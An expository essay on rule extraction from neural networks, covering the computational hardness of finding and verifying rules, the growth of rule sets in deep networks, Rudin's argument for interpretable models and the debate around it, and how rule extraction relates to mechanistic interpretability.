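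The people in Fürnkranz's study judged whether rules sounded believable, whereas Huysmans's students had to use the rules they were given. A longer rule can sound more convincing and still be harder to apply. Misplaced conviction is a particular risk in rule extraction, because a plausible rule that the network does not follow could persuade a doctor to trust the network for the wrong reason.

None of these experiments tested whether people who read extracted rules could predict what the network would do. Researchers would have to show people the rules and ask them to predict the network's answers to new cases, including some where the rules and the network disagree. Someone who understood the rules perfectly would get only those cases wrong, so the scores would depend on both how comprehensible the rules were and how closely they matched the network.

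### Why the shortest rules are hard to find

Even if everyone agreed that the shortest faithful description was the best one, a computer might be unable to find it in a reasonable time. Here is why. Take four statements about two inputs that are each true or false:

- x1 or x2
- not x1, or x2
- x1, or not x2
- not x1, or not x2

We can build a network with one threshold unit for each of the four statements. Each unit turns on when its statement is true, and the output turns on when all four units are on. No input makes all four statements true, so the output is always off, and the shortest description of when it turns on is "never". If we remove the fourth statement and its unit, the input (1,1) turns the output on.

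A method that always finds the shortest description must therefore determine whether a list of statements can all be true together. This is the *satisfiability problem*. With two inputs, a person can solve it by trying all four combinations of input values, but nobody has found a method that quickly solves every case with hundreds of inputs and statements that each mention three of them. Computer scientists call a problem *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would also solve satisfiability and thousands of related problems quickly, and most believe that no such method exists.

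Mostefa Golea, who co-wrote the 1998 follow-up, had analysed the difficulty of rule extraction in 1996. According to Zhou, he found that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and so is learning rules directly from the data. NP-hardness alone is therefore no reason to skip the network and learn rules from the examples.

Checking rules that have already been found can be hard too. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether a rule holds for every input is *co-NP-complete*, both for networks of ReLU units and for networks of on-off units. A false rule always has a short disproof, such as an input that breaks it, but no one knows how to give every true rule a short proof. His proof for ReLU networks uses a construction like the one above, in which the rule "the output is always below 1" holds exactly when the statements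 cannot all be true.

Wurm also calls a set of rules consistent if some network could satisfy all of them, which is another meaning of the word. The rules "if x is at most 0, the output is 0" and "if x is between −1 and 1, the output is 1" are inconsistent because they give different outputs for x = 0. He calls a set exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input. For if-then, M-of-N and oblique rules, checking either property is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in the class co-NP.

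He adds a stricter limit, which doesn't depend on computing time. A finite, consistent and exhaustive set of such rules can describe a ReLU network only if the network gives the same output for every input. Suppose a network's output equals its input between 0 and 1, and ten rules each cover a tenth of that range, such as "if x is between 0.3 and 0.4, so is the output". A second network's output could differ slightly from its input between 0.3 and 0.4 and still satisfy all ten rules. Adding more rules would reduce the possible difference but never eliminate it.

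This theorem is about numerical outputs. If the same network's answer is "yes" whenever its output is above 0.5, two rules determine the answer for every x. The theorem is therefore a serious limit for a network that predicts a position or a price, but much less serious for a classifier.

Wurm writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had previously tried to verify extracted rules. He seems to have missed Thrun's validity interval analysis, which did so thirty years earlier. Thrun's method still fits the new results, because it can fail to prove a true rule or need an enormous number of small boxes.

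### What worst-case hardness means in practice

These proofs concern the hardest networks that anyone could build. If NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists believe, no program can check every rule on every network both correctly and quickly. But the networks in the proofs were built only to encode logic puzzles, so a network trained on medical records or road images may be easier to check. Satisfiability solvers routinely solve industrial problems with more than a million variables, because those problems have a structure that the solvers can exploit. Verification tools have likewise proved properties of the collision-avoidance networks.

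However, an engineer cannot count on this, because there is no general way to tell beforehand whether a particular network will take a minute or a century, and no theory explains which trained networks are easy. The proofs also don't rule out approximate methods. TREPAN always finishes at its size limit because it doesn't guarantee the shortest tree or a perfect one. Hardness explains why researchers had to give up either exactness or speed on large networks, but it is not the main reason rules for large networks are hard to read.

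### Pixels and layers

Pixels make poor conditions for rules, as they would have for ALVINN's bridge. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives a network 150,528 numbers, and if the camera moves slightly, the same object lands on different pixels, so different conditions hold. A pixel-based rule for "dog" would need a version for every position, size and pose.

Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton tried to get round this in 2017. They trained a tree to imitate a network that recognised handwritten digits, and each question in the tree used a weighted sum of all 784 pixels instead of testing one. The network was right on 99.2 per cent of the test digits. A tree trained on the data alone reached 94.5 per cent at best, and one trained on the network's output probabilities reached 96.8 per cent. Imitating the network therefore improved the tree, but the tree still made about four times as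 many errors as the network. With eight levels, such a tree has 255 questions and nearly 200,000 weights. By viewing the weights as pictures, as Pomerleau did with ALVINN, a person can follow the eight questions that lead to one answer, but cannot read the whole tree.

Depth causes a separate problem for decompositional methods, which substitute the rules for one layer into the rules for the next. Suppose every unit comes on when at least 2 of its 3 inputs are on, and no two units share an input. As a list of plain conjunctions, each unit needs three rules. The list for the whole network grows as follows:

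| Layers of units | Inputs | Units | Plain rules from inputs to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 27 |
| 3 | 27 | 13 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 81 | 40 | 14,348,907 |

No shorter list of plain conjunctions exists for this network. The 40 units have 160 weights and biases in total, so the explanation is far longer than the network. Skipping the substitution would leave 40 short rules, one per unit, but these would mention hidden units and would help a reader only if those units represented meaningful concepts.

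El Mekkaoui and colleagues consider this the weak point of the approach, because neural networks learn distributed representations, in which many units together represent a concept. For deep networks, a method that writes a rule for each unit could therefore describe the units precisely but miss the concepts.

### What the 2023 review found

El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 81 methods, of which 78 were meant to describe the whole network and only 3 to explain single decisions. Most of the 81 were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers.

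One exception is DeepRED, published in 2016. It fits a decision tree to each unit, using the activations in the layer below as inputs, and merges the results layer by layer. According to the review, its running time can grow exponentially with both network depth and the amount of training data. A successor, REM-D, merges rules as soon as it produces them, which saves time and memory but does not remove the exponential growth. A later method, ECLAIRE, does overcome it, according to the review.

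Even when extraction is fast, the resulting rules can be hard to read. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that large networks can yield too many redundant or irrelevant rules, and that researchers have paid too little attention to pruning them. Pruning shortens the rules, but unless it removes only redundant ones, readability again conflicts with fidelity.

The review concludes that surrogate models, which need only a network's inputs and outputs, suit deep networks best. It starts from four requirements that Thrun set out in 1995: a method should work with any architecture, make no assumptions about training, produce correct rules, and state them in a language that is both expressive and compact. Surrogates easily meet the first two requirements but do not guarantee correct rules, and the review itself calls them approximations. Recommending them therefore means accepting an imperfect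 description because the alternatives cannot handle networks of this size.

Another response is to write rules about something other than pixels. In one method covered by the review, a decision tree explains a network's answers in terms of factors found in its hidden layers. This shortens the rules, but someone still has to work out what each factor means.

### Rudin's case for readable models

If an extracted explanation has to be long, unfaithful or both, it may be better to use a model that doesn't need one. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made this argument in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

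Her central point is that an explanation either makes the black box unnecessary or is wrong for some of the people it is supposed to protect. An explanation that always gave the same answer as the black box could replace it. One that agrees with the model for 90 per cent of defendants misdescribes it for the other 10 per cent, and the defendants cannot tell which group they are in.

Rudin also argued that readable models don't have to be less accurate, at least when the features in the data are already meaningful. She compared COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a secret formula to predict whether defendants will commit another crime, with a rule list that uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list was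 about as accurate as COMPAS on data from a Florida county.

Some older medical results suggest the same thing. The statisticians Brian and Ruth Ripley compared linear models with neural networks for predicting which breast cancer patients would survive. When both treated survival as a yes-or-no question, the linear model was right for 67 per cent of 476 test patients and the network for 68 per cent. Their other comparisons on these patients were similarly close. On 205 melanoma patients, networks did better in several comparisons that counted a missed death as twice as bad as a false alarm, though there was too little data to establish most of the differences.

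A small network can be a compromise between accuracy and ease of explanation. Porto and Fogel describe networks that recognised malignant breast biopsies using nine inputs and two hidden units. The best networks from 16 trials classified an average of 98 per cent of 283 test cases correctly. Each network had at most 23 weights and biases. Porto and Fogel expect simpler networks to be easier to explain, but they did not test this on anyone.

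The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite side in the same year. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding its effects. They rely on trials that show how well a treatment works and for whom. London argued that they should judge a diagnostic program the same way and not give up accuracy for an explanation. His argument is good when a readable model is less accurate and the trial matches how people will use the program. It is weaker for the pneumonia project, where a model that endangered patients with asthma would have passed a test on ordinary hospital records.

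Experiments also cast doubt on the assumption that people who can read a model will find its faults. In a series that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its answers. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's answers. But participants who saw the formula were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. Most people are not trained to check such formulas, and a doctor with time to study a graph of asthma risk may do better. Still, Rudin's argument depends on readers who look for faults as well as on models they can read.

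Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images and language, because there the inputs have no ready meaning. For images, she pointed to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so that a bird's head counts as evidence because it looks like the head of a known species. One such network lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on bird photographs, its developers reported in 2019. Two years later, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that small changes to an image, including ordinary JPEG compression, could alter which parts the network matched, even when a person saw no difference. People could see which parts were matched, but not how the hidden layers judged similarity. For general language tasks, no readable model comes close to the large networks, so anyone who needs those abilities has to explain the networks or rely on testing.

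### Rules for behaviour and accounts of mechanism

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, suggest that earlier researchers were trying to explain the wrong thing. They write that methods such as LIME describe how the output responds to the input, while mechanistic interpretability is meant to identify the algorithm the network carries out.

The hand-built and trained exclusive-or networks illustrate the difference. A pedagogical method extracts the same rules from both with perfect fidelity, so the rules predict every answer the intact networks give. But the rules don't predict that the hand-built network gets (1,1) wrong when its "both on" unit is switched off, or that the trained network gets (0,0) wrong without its "neither on" unit.

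Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Faithful rules are enough for a rejected loan applicant, but an engineer who wants to remove a fault without damaging the rest of the network needs to know how the network computes its answers. So does anyone who wants to predict its behaviour on untested inputs, since two mechanisms that agree on all the test examples may differ elsewhere.

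Sawant and Krejčí's contrast is fair to TREPAN and LIME, but not to all of the early work. KT and MofN were designed to describe what each unit computes, although single units were often the wrong parts to describe. Newer work on sparse features and circuits looks for better parts and adds a test that the early methods usually lacked. Sawant and Krejčí describe a cycle in which researchers divide a network into components, propose what each one does, and change the components to see whether the network responds as predicted. If it does not, they revise the division or the proposal and try again.

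They also say that the work depends on the *universality hypothesis*, that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Without it, they say, the effort would be practically doomed, because every network might need its own explanation. The hypothesis is close to the consistency that Zhou described, but it concerns networks' internal workings rather than their answers. The two exclusive-or networks show that it does not hold for every pair of networks that do the same job, although one of them was designed by hand. "Doomed" seems too strong. A company that has to explain a network it is using needs to understand that network's mechanism, even if the next one works differently, but it would have to repeat the analysis each time it retrained the network.
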